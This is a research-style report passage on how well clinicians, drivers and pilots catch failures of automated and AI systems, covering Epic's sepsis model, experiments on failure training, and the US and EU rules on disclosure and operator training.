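Michigan's nurses did notice that the model was producing too many alerts. They reported this in April 2020, a few weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, and the hospital paused the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) then counted how often the score had reached 6 at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

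The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. But nurses could see that something had changed because the alerts interrupted them.

Nurses had no comparable way to notice missed cases. If a patient developed sepsis without an alert, the nurse saw the same screen as for the tens of thousands of patients who never had sepsis. Anyone who later diagnosed the sepsis would have had to think to look up the old scores to discover the miss. Researchers needed a study of 38,455 hospital stays to establish that the model missed two cases in three, so nurses could not be expected to learn this from experience.

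### Evaluations of later versions

Version 2 performed better than version 1 in a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. They tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four health systems, using data collected as the model ran. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. All four systems had adjusted version 2 to their own patients, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from local tuning.

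To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold for each one at the level that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Threshold score | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% |

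At these thresholds, a score of 20 would cause an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. A nurse who changed jobs could see the same score under the same product name and need to interpret it differently. False alerts also remain common. At Michigan, about seven in eight flagged visits did not involve sepsis.

The last column shows a limitation that could be explained to staff in one sentence. According to Epic's guidance, version 2 cannot make accurate predictions in the first hour of a visit until the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. If those cases count as missed, the model detected about 42% (0.6 × 0.7) of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill on arrival, but the lack of an alert could reassure a triage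 nurse who doesn't know about the limitation.

Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model saves lives. They report that, by Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the better version, version 2, in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models, including those for conditions other than sepsis, generally did worse in outside studies than in the company's own reports. The review covered 22 studies at 34 sites, and the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, according to TechTarget. Most of this evidence concerns older versions of the models.

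### Whether staff know which AI tools they work with

Recent surveys cover nurses' opinions of AI much more than whether nurses know where it is used. The market research firm Black Book Research polled 202 nurses in August 2026, and 66% reported using predictive risk alerts, 59% AI staffing tools and 51% software that drafts notes, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports the firm's survey of more than 500 US nurses, nearly 65% of whom said they used more AI tools than a year earlier.

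Nurses can report only the AI they know about, so these figures leave out any AI they use without knowing it. If 66% report using risk alerts, the other 34% might work in hospitals without them, or might see the alerts every day without knowing that a model produces them. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare each hospital's list of installed tools with the tools that staff on each unit could name.

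The Black Book survey also found that 48% of nurses were dissatisfied with how their hospitals had introduced AI. This does not show that they lacked knowledge of it, since a nurse may dislike a tool because they understand it. TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* reports that in a 2025 survey by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells clinical information software, 40% of healthcare professionals had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. These figures also do not show whether staff know about the AI their employers have installed, because they cover only tools that employers had not approved.

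Some of the Black Book results are relevant to whether staff can catch failures. Only 38% of the nurses felt safe overriding AI, and 33% said they were less willing to report a near miss. About half had changed when they documented care, or the order in which they gave it, to avoid being flagged. Late documentation could also make a model like Epic's less accurate. If a nurse delays entering a fast heart rate, the next score uses an older reading. A nurse who doesn't know that the model uses these entries has no reason to expect this.

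Wells and Park (2026) make the most direct claim that hospitals leave nurses uninformed, in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre critical of the AI industry. They call the arrival of AI in healthcare "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert". The report opens with "Susan", a fictional nurse who encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one night shift and cannot find anyone able to override the scheduling system. Susan is a composite of different nurses' experiences, so her shift does not show that any one nurse encounters all eight.

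The researchers' evidence came from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, followed by a workshop with about 60, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against the way hospitals use AI. HCA objected that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to judge Timpani. The researchers accept that they cannot say how common these experiences are. Interviews like these can establish that some nurses were not told about changes and suggest questions for a larger survey.

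A psychiatric nurse in Missouri told the report's researchers that nobody at his hospital could change the schedules Timpani published, and that he could reach the team in charge only through the app. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override the schedules. Both accounts could be true if someone at the hospital had that power and the nurse did not know who. In an earlier survey by the union, which Advisory Board (2024) summarised, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions about patients said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. Some of them may also have had a way to do so that they did not know about.

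Staff can also use a tool every day without being told clearly what it is. Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, started using Datavant in 2026 to prepare information for insurers. They thought it was meant to clear a backlog after a strike, but managers told them to keep using it, and the hospital later laid them off. In Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), Montefiore denies that it replaced anyone with Datavant. Its spokesperson called the software a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. The spokesperson did not say whether it uses AI, but Datavant describes it as an AI platform on its website.

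These surveys cover training even less than awareness. To prepare for generated notes, nurses at the Miami Beach hospital helped design the new way of working, wrote scripts and practised speaking their findings before they used the software with patients. They had to learn to do this because the software cannot draft a note if nobody speaks. A sepsis score runs whether or not anyone has trained the nurse who receives the alert, so a hospital can more easily omit that training.

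### Reasons for telling staff less

Chris Harper, chief information officer of the University of Kansas Health System, said in KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026) that companies pitch hundreds of new health technology products a month. Most of these products never reach a ward. Even if a real nurse worked with all eight kinds of AI in Susan's shift, ten minutes of training on each would take 80 minutes. Keeping the nurse's knowledge up to date is harder, because a hospital may change a threshold or install a new version without changing what the nurse sees.

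A reference that staff can consult suits this problem better than a single course. Mount Sinai Health System in New York, which is separate from the Miami Beach hospital, has a code of conduct that covers the specifications and uses of its AI products. It also sends notices, holds town hall meetings and runs a help service. Its chief AI officer described these measures as a way to steer staff towards approved tools, and they may also tell staff which tools the hospital has. He did not say how many people read the notices. Ethiopian Airlines also had difficulty knowing whether pilots had read Boeing's bulletin, which it sent through an electronic document system.

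Another reason is that clinicians already receive too many messages. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns against giving radiologists more and more complex interfaces. Mongan, who drew the lessons from the 737 MAX, co-wrote it. The statement also calls it essential to teach users the limits and risks of AI models. These aims are compatible if the explanation comes with the alert and replaces something less useful. For instance, a sepsis alert could state that about one in eight patients flagged at this hospital has sepsis.

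Telling nurses how often alerts are false could also do harm. A nurse who learns that seven alerts in eight are false may start to ignore them, much as Therac-25 operators became used to pressing P to continue after error messages. But in the 2021 Michigan study, patients with an alert had a 12% probability of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for patients overall. That difference may justify a quick look at the patient but not automatic treatment. Nurses who know the figure can respond in proportion. Without it, they have to judge from experience how much to trust the alerts, and they see the false alerts but not most of the cases the software misses.

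Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Brady and colleagues accept that transparency must be balanced against the loss of proprietary information and the risks of privacy breaches and malicious attacks. But they want users to know a tool's purpose, the conditions in which it works and how accurate it should be, and a company can disclose all of this without publishing its formula. Michigan's researchers measured the sepsis model's accuracy by comparing stored scores with patients' outcomes, and a hospital that does the same can give its staff the results.

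Many hospitals do not have the data scientists to do this. They depend on the vendor's figures and have to find out for themselves how the vendor defined sepsis and its time of onset.

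## Experiments on preparing people for automation failure

A hospital that wants nurses to catch a sepsis model's mistakes can tell them what the model misses, or let them practise on cases where it fails. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on drivers, engineering students and pilots. Telling people about a system's limits changes what they believe about it and how closely they supervise it, but the evidence is mixed on whether they then respond better to a failure. Practice has larger effects, but people who have practised on one kind of failure may be no better at catching another.

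### What telling drivers achieves

Partial driving automation steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. These systems generally use machine learning to recognise lanes and vehicles in camera images. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US road safety charity, reports a detailed test of how to describe such a system to drivers, involving 90 people who had never used one.

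All the drivers used a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, on which the researchers had hidden the branding. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what the system could do, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Within each half, a third of the drivers read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third rode along for a demonstration. Both versions contained the important safety information and nothing false, but in the AutonoDrive video a smiling driver sat with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

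All but two of the 90 drivers understood that they had to keep watching the road. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in each of the eight situations the researchers described. The drivers then drove about 31 miles on a motorway.

| Result | DriveAssist (limits) | AutonoDrive (capabilities) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% | Yes |
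| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% | Yes |
| Time with both feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% | Yes |
| Took more than 5 seconds to take back the wheel | 6% | 23% | Not at the 4-second cutoff that the researchers tested |

The last row matters most for safety and is the least certain. Near the end of the outward leg, the system beeped, flashed a red light, and handed control back without advance notice. The researchers counted a response of more than four seconds as too slow. At that cutoff, a difference as large as the observed one would occur by chance about one time in five (p = 0.22). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet on the study gives the five-second result without this caveat. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut short the longest delays. The hand positions are ambiguous too, because Super Cruise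 allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel.

The drivers who rode along for a demonstration were the least likely to take back control within four seconds. Of these drivers, 70% knew that the system would steer only on limited-access highways, compared with 97% of the others. They had just watched a researcher use the system successfully, which may have done more to build their confidence in it than to teach them its limits.

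An uneventful drive also made people more confident. Before it, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed the system would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high, and afterwards 62% did. The two groups' answers about avoiding collisions also became more alike, but only because the DriveAssist group grew more confident. In *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) found a similar effect over six weeks in a driving simulator. Limitations that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models.

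In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), 96 participants drove a modified Infiniti whose steering system the researchers could make more or less capable. The researchers separately led each driver to expect a more or less capable system, so some drivers had inaccurate information. On public roads, drivers who expected a more capable system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of its actual capability.

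The same drivers then drove on a test track while texting, watching a video or doing neither. Midway through, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been out of sight. What the drivers had learned about the system did not affect how quickly they responded. The surprise led all the groups to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their reported trust in the system did not change significantly.

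There is some evidence that information can affect the response itself. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety summarises a 2018 German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, in which drivers read material that either promoted or lowered trust in an automated car. Those who read the trust-promoting material looked away from the road for longer, reacted more slowly when the car handed back control in a critical situation, and were more likely to crash. The simulated car was more automated than the Cadillac or the Infiniti, which may explain why the information made more difference.

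### The missing experiment on existence

Every driver in these experiments knew that the automation was there. Beggiato and Krems came closest to the situation of the Lion Air pilots by giving one group a description that left out the system's problems, but even that group knew it was using adaptive cruise control.

No published experiment appears to have hidden an automatic function from half its operators, made the function fail, and compared how the two halves diagnosed the problem. Researchers could do this in a simulator with volunteers who agreed to be told the full purpose only afterwards, although each volunteer could take part only once. For now, the claim that simply knowing about a system helps people catch its failures depends on accident investigations and reasoning like the earlier Bayes' rule example.

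Disclosure also works only if operators take it in. In a survey of car owners by the motoring organisation AAA (2019), few respondents had looked for information about their cars' driver assistance, and many had misconceptions about it. Videos may make the material more appealing. *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, a Virginia Tech study, found that people who received videos felt more familiar with the technology than people who had only the owner's manual. But feeling familiar with a system is different from knowing its details, and participants were less sure about alerts and appropriate use than about the systems' purpose.

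### Practising on failures

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used AutoCAMS, a simulation in which one person supervises a spacecraft's life support, to study the effects of practice. When a part breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The experimenters decide in advance when the aid will be wrong. Operators can check a diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for 10 seconds. The clicks show what each operator looked at before accepting the aid's advice.

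In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid, and later excluded one of them. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also failed twice during training by raising no alarm for a real fault. For the other half, it handled all ten training faults correctly. Each student then took a test in which the aid handled nine faults correctly and raised no alarm for the tenth.

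Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before conditions became extreme. Among those who had practised with missed alarms, 18% failed to notice it. These percentages fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the groups were tiny, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If practice made no difference, the probability that at least 8 of the 10 students who missed the fault would come from the group that had only heard the warning is:

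(45 × 55 + 10 × 11 + 1) ÷ 352,716 ≈ 0.7%

The bottom number is the number of ways to pick 10 students out of 21. The top number is how many of those ways put 8, 9 or 10 of them in that group.

Three faults later, the aid missed another one, and the gap between the groups almost disappeared (22% and 18%). By then, the students who had only heard the warning had also experienced a missed alarm. Operators can therefore learn the same lesson from a real failure at work as from practice, but the failure may do harm before they learn it.

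The practice did not help when the aid gave wrong advice. For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the two groups. Before accepting the aid's earlier diagnoses, both groups had looked at about 60% of the readings needed to verify them.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), in which students practised with wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. These students checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. Each kind of practice improved checking only of the function that had failed. By analogy, nurses who have practised spotting false sepsis alerts may be no better at noticing sepsis when the model gives no alert.

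In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey measured both how much people checked an automated aid's diagnoses and whether they rejected wrong ones, because people who check more can still accept wrong advice. The 88 students in the study first had to pass a test of finding faults without the aid. The researchers told them all that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. It then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

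Two of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure followed the wrong advice at the end (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%). Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had experienced the early failure checked 97% of the necessary readings and the others checked 92%.

The result on wrong advice is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the early failure made no difference. The test gave a value of 5.10, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. If one more student who had experienced the early failure had followed the wrong advice, the value would have been about 3.5, below the threshold.

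Encouraging people to check more would have helped only some of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice. Six had skipped information they needed. The other five had looked at everything, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. Training for such people would have to include practice in interpreting the readings, for instance by having them state what they expect to see before they look.

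*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or beginners. This is compatible with the Berlin experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some people in both experiments followed wrong advice even after being warned and experiencing a failure. The review is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but Reichenbach's result suggests that the right experience can make such mistakes less common.

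### Practising without knowing what comes next

The Berlin students had heard that the aid might fail. Operators at work often have no particular reason to expect a failure, and their training may not prepare them for an unexpected one. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies covered in their regular training. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way to the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

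The experiment varied only whether the pilots knew what was about to happen, not what they knew about the aircraft. Predictable training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising when they need it. The simulator exercises that pilots completed before the 737 MAX returned to service could have the same weakness if the pilots knew which fault was coming.

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) tested whether less predictable and more varied practice prepares pilots better for surprises. Twenty pilots practised dealing with control problems in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised the failures in a predictable way, and the other ten practised the same failures in a less predictable and more varied way. All of them then faced a surprise scenario in which they had to apply what they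 had learned. The pilots with the varied training understood the problem better and performed better. There was no significant difference between the groups on control tests that did not depend on the training.

During training, the pilots with the varied exercises took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the two methods by performance in the training session could have chosen the worse one. The study was small and concerned faults in an aircraft's controls, not misleading automation. But adding unpredictable practice to an airline's or hospital's existing simulator sessions takes few extra resources, because the instructor can vary the order and circumstances of the exercises.

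### Clinicians who receive wrong AI advice

There is less evidence on clinicians, and much of it measures the harm that bad advice causes instead of ways to prevent it. A 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. When an AI model made systematically biased predictions, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Showing some clinicians image-based explanations of the predictions did not significantly reduce the harm. The study predates most clinical use of chatbots and did not test training.

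Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use an AI system with an understanding of its capabilities, limits and risks. Each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

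Physicians who received the faulty advice averaged 73% diagnostic accuracy across all six cases, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was roughly 23 points lower, about twice the overall difference.

The trial is evidence that 20 hours of general training does not fully protect physicians from being misled by wrong advice. The trial varied the quality of the advice, but every physician had taken the training, so it cannot show that the training was useless. Without the training, the faulty advice might have done even more harm.

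To measure the value of training, researchers would need to train half the clinicians on a particular tool's known errors and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. It would need to be larger than Qazi's. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who follow wrong advice without and with the training, a standard formula for the number of clinicians in each group is:

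n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the training reduces the proportion from 40% to 25% and each clinician sees one wrong recommendation, the trial would need about 150 clinicians in each group. Showing each clinician several wrong recommendations would reduce this number, but researchers would have to mix them with correct ones so that the clinicians did not learn to reject everything.

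### Skill loss and recovery

Training that covers only the signs of failure does not prepare operators to do the job without the automation. Bainbridge argued that someone who takes over manually needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, because the process has probably gone wrong and will need unusual actions.

How much skill people lose may depend on how much the system does for them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids with different degrees of automation and found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated one. An employer could therefore preserve some skill by choosing a tool that leaves part of the task to the operator, although that tool would provide less help.

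In medicine, the clearest warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. A study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites, found that doctors who regularly used such software detected adenomas less often when they worked without it, with the detection rate falling by 6.0 percentage points. The study was observational, so differences in patients or working conditions could explain part of the decline. It also did not test whether regular practice without AI would have prevented the decline.

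People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direct instruction, may face a more demanding form of the same problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. It recommends that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise their own fatigue, and set up routines that preserve their expertise. It is a position paper and reports no experiment, so these measures are plausible but untested in this setting.

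### The proposals in "Flight rules for clinical AI"

*Flight rules for clinical AI* contains the most developed set of proposals for clinicians. Its ten authors are mostly eye specialists, but some are from Lufthansa's flight safety department. They base their argument on aviation's experience and report no new data. The experiments above indirectly support some of their proposals.

| Proposal | How it would work | Evidence |
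|---|---|---|
| Simulated AI failures | Clinicians practise when to trust, question and override the AI, then discuss their decisions | Practice with failures helped engineering students in AutoCAMS |
| Unannounced breaks | The AI becomes unavailable without warning, to see whether clinicians can work safely without it | Unpredictable training helped pilots, but this is not a test of the breaks themselves |
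| Minimum unaided practice | Clinicians handle a set quota of cases without AI | The colonoscopy study suggests a need, but not that a quota would meet it |
| Regular measurement | Hospitals test clinicians' accuracy without AI | The UK's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its graders, but not to prevent skill loss from AI |
| Delayed access for trainees | Students and junior doctors learn to diagnose before they use AI | The article cites evidence that people learn less deeply with AI tools |

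None of these experiments tested the proposal in clinical work. Trials should probably start with simulated failures, because they have the best experimental support and put no patient at risk. Unannounced breaks from the AI could harm patients if the AI is helping, so hospitals could begin with stored cases or a second reader who still has the AI's output. Minimum practice would also be easy to study by randomly assigning doctors in a hospital to different quotas and comparing their unaided accuracy after a year.

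The article also suggests that hospitals monitor how often clinicians agree with the AI, as a sign of overreliance. A high rate is difficult to interpret by itself, because a clinician should usually agree with an accurate tool. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and a clinician working alone is right on 85%. If their errors are independent, they will agree this often:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%

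Agreement of 95% would then suggest that the clinician is following the AI, but it would not show whether this helps or harms patients. The rate of agreement on cases where the AI was wrong is more informative. Hospitals can measure it only by waiting until they know the correct diagnosis or by inserting test cases with known answers.

The article also recommends that clinicians who no longer understand the system do what pilots are supposed to do, which is to reduce the level of automation step by step, or switch it off entirely, until they understand the situation again. A clinician can do this with a closed-loop anaesthesia system that has a manual mode. It is harder with a reconstructed scan or a generated note, because the clinician may not have the original data or any way to turn the AI off.

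### The cost of training and the risk of distrust

According to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, European airline pilots must spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, or an average of 16 hours a year. A hospital that required the same of 1,000 clinicians would need 16,000 hours of their time a year. If a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year, that equals the working time of more than nine people, not counting instructors and equipment. Requiring one hour a year from each clinician would take a little over half of one full-time employee's hours.

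An hour would not cover much, because the Berlin experiments suggest that operators need to practise with each important kind of failure separately. Hospitals would have to prioritise tools whose failures are serious and hard to notice. They also have little guidance on how to use the time. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) reports that training can improve drivers' understanding, but that little is known about which features make it effective. The Berlin experiments tested students within hours of the failures, so they do not show how often people need to repeat the practice.

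Training could also do harm by making people reject good advice. Let e be the proportion of cases in which the AI is wrong. Suppose training reduces the probability that clinicians follow wrong advice by a, but raises the probability that they reject correct advice by b. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the training helps only when:

e × a > (1 − e) × b

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a is 16 percentage points, the difference that Reichenbach and colleagues found. The training then does more harm than good if b exceeds 0.05 × 0.16 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.8 percentage points, which is one extra rejection for about every 120 pieces of correct advice. When a tool is very accurate, even a small rise in unjustified distrust can outweigh the errors that training prevents. A larger b would be acceptable if following wrong advice were much more harmful than rejecting correct advice,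 as it might be for a drug dose. Trials should therefore measure both kinds of mistake and include enough correct advice to detect a small rise in rejections.

The existing experiments give some reassurance that preparing people for automation failure does not make them too distrustful to use it. In the AAA Foundation's study, drivers in all six groups used the system for 92% to 93% of the route, so emphasising its limits did not discourage them from using it, although the researchers had encouraged them to do so. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who had experienced an early failure trusted the aid less at first, but their trust partly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. They checked more readings than the other students without taking significantly longer.

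Not telling people about a system's limits can make them distrust it. In Beggiato and Krems' six-week experiment, drivers who received a full description of the cruise control trusted it more as they used it. Drivers whose description left out its problems came to trust it less, and their trust did not recover during the experiment.

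## Rules that require disclosure and training

Employers can train people on a system's failures only if its maker has described those failures. Boeing left MCAS out of its manuals, and VA inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about the unknown queue. Legislators and regulators now require makers to disclose more, but a maker can often comply by informing a regulator or a customer's managers. Fewer rules require anyone to pass the information on to the people who operate the system.

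### The US aircraft certification law of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Its disclosure section is now part of the U.S. Code. It covers companies that hold or want a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, for a large aircraft of the kind airlines use. The FAA must require these companies to submit five kinds of "safety critical information":

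1. The design, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates something needed to control the aircraft or otherwise changes its flight path or airspeed.
2. The same details for autopilots and autothrottles, including how they display their modes.
3. Any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic.
4. Any handling problem that would break the certification rules if software did not correct it.
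5. A safety assessment of the systems in items 1 and 2, and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

All of this goes to the FAA, and part of it must also reach pilots. The FAA must ensure that the aircraft's manuals describe how the systems in item 1 operate and include procedures for crews to follow when one fails or behaves abnormally. A company that knowingly violates these requirements faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it.

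MCAS would fall under item 1, because it moved the stabilizer without a command. Pilots should therefore learn from the manuals that such a system exists, what it does and what to do if it fails. Congress did not expressly require the manuals to state which sensors the system relies on or what its failures look like. Companies must tell the FAA how the system can fail, but the manual might need only a short description and a checklist.

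The law is less clear about autothrottles, which caused the confusion on Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214. The law lists them as a separate item, and its requirement for manuals refers only to item 1. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule to implement the law, includes autopilots and autothrottles among the systems that item 1 covers, if their failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

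This condition could weaken the law. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation "major", one level below hazardous. Under the guidance that the FAA describes, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one up to once in 10 million. A company that underestimates the severity of a failure could therefore leave the system out of item 1. The law's own wording is broader and includes any system that changes the flight path without a command, whatever its rating. Item 4 would also have covered MCAS, which the FAA names as an example there, but Congress did not extend the manual requirement to item 4.

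### The unfinished FAA rule

Under the FAA's 2024 proposal, a company would submit its safety critical information within a year of applying for a certificate, or six months before the date it wanted the certificate, whichever came first. It would then have three business days to report any discovery or design change that materially altered what it had submitted. Companies that already held certificates would have 90 days to submit anything they knew but had not disclosed. The information would have to go to the FAA itself, rather than to the manufacturers' employees who do some certification work on its behalf, as Boeing's did for the MAX.

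This rule would have required Boeing to report the expansion of MCAS within three business days. The report might still not have put MCAS in the manuals, because FAA flight-test staff knew about the expansion in 2016 but the FAA group that set pilot training did not. The proposal treats a changed assumption about pilots or their training as a material alteration, so a report would at least identify why the change mattered, but someone at the FAA would still have to send it to the right colleagues.

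The FAA was still working on the rule in March 2025, when it issued interim guidance titled *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*. The guidance explains how companies can label safety critical information in the certification plans they already submit, and states that it does not have the force of law. The FAA's record of the notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2025), gives its cancellation date as 17 March 2026. The FAA issued a replacement under the same title (2026) a week after that date. The only final rule in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), a list updated on 15 September, was about cockpit voice recorders.

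Congress ordered the FAA to require disclosure, but the FAA has not yet done so. The delay may affect penalties, because a company might argue that it cannot violate a requirement that has not been imposed. Older rules would still apply. Since about 1970, manufacturers have had to report certain failures and defects promptly, and applicants already have to analyse how their systems can fail.

Congress addressed training separately in section 44743 of the same chapter, as listed in Civic Source's *Title 49, Chapter 447*. The FAA must independently review a manufacturer's proposals for how much training a new airliner requires. Until the FAA has decided, the manufacturer may not offer buyers financial incentives tied to the amount of training. This addresses the commercial pressure behind MCAS more directly than the disclosure rules do.

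### Europe's proposal for AI in aviation

The US law does not distinguish between written rules and machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules specifically for AI. It published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. These proposals impose no duties until EASA adopts them.

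EASA presents its first proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the technical requirements for high-risk AI systems, including the maker's instructions and the design features that let a person oversee the system. The employer's duty to assign trained people comes later, in Section 3. The first proposal is therefore mainly a basis for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. Detailed training requirements for pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics would fit better in the second proposal, because each group already has its own licensing and training rules.

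In the aviation training press, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists transparency and human oversight among the challenges the proposal addresses. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It sorts AI systems into four broad levels by their relationship with the human user. These levels could help match training to the task, since a pilot who reads a suggestion needs different practice from one who supervises a system that acts.

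### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to most sectors and places separate duties on makers, which it calls providers, and on organisations that use AI, which it calls deployers. Four articles matter most for operators:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as adopted in 2024 | Makers and organisations that use AI | Take measures to give staff enough AI literacy for the systems they work with |
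| 13 | Makers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions covering the purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and meaning of the output |
| 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop it |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

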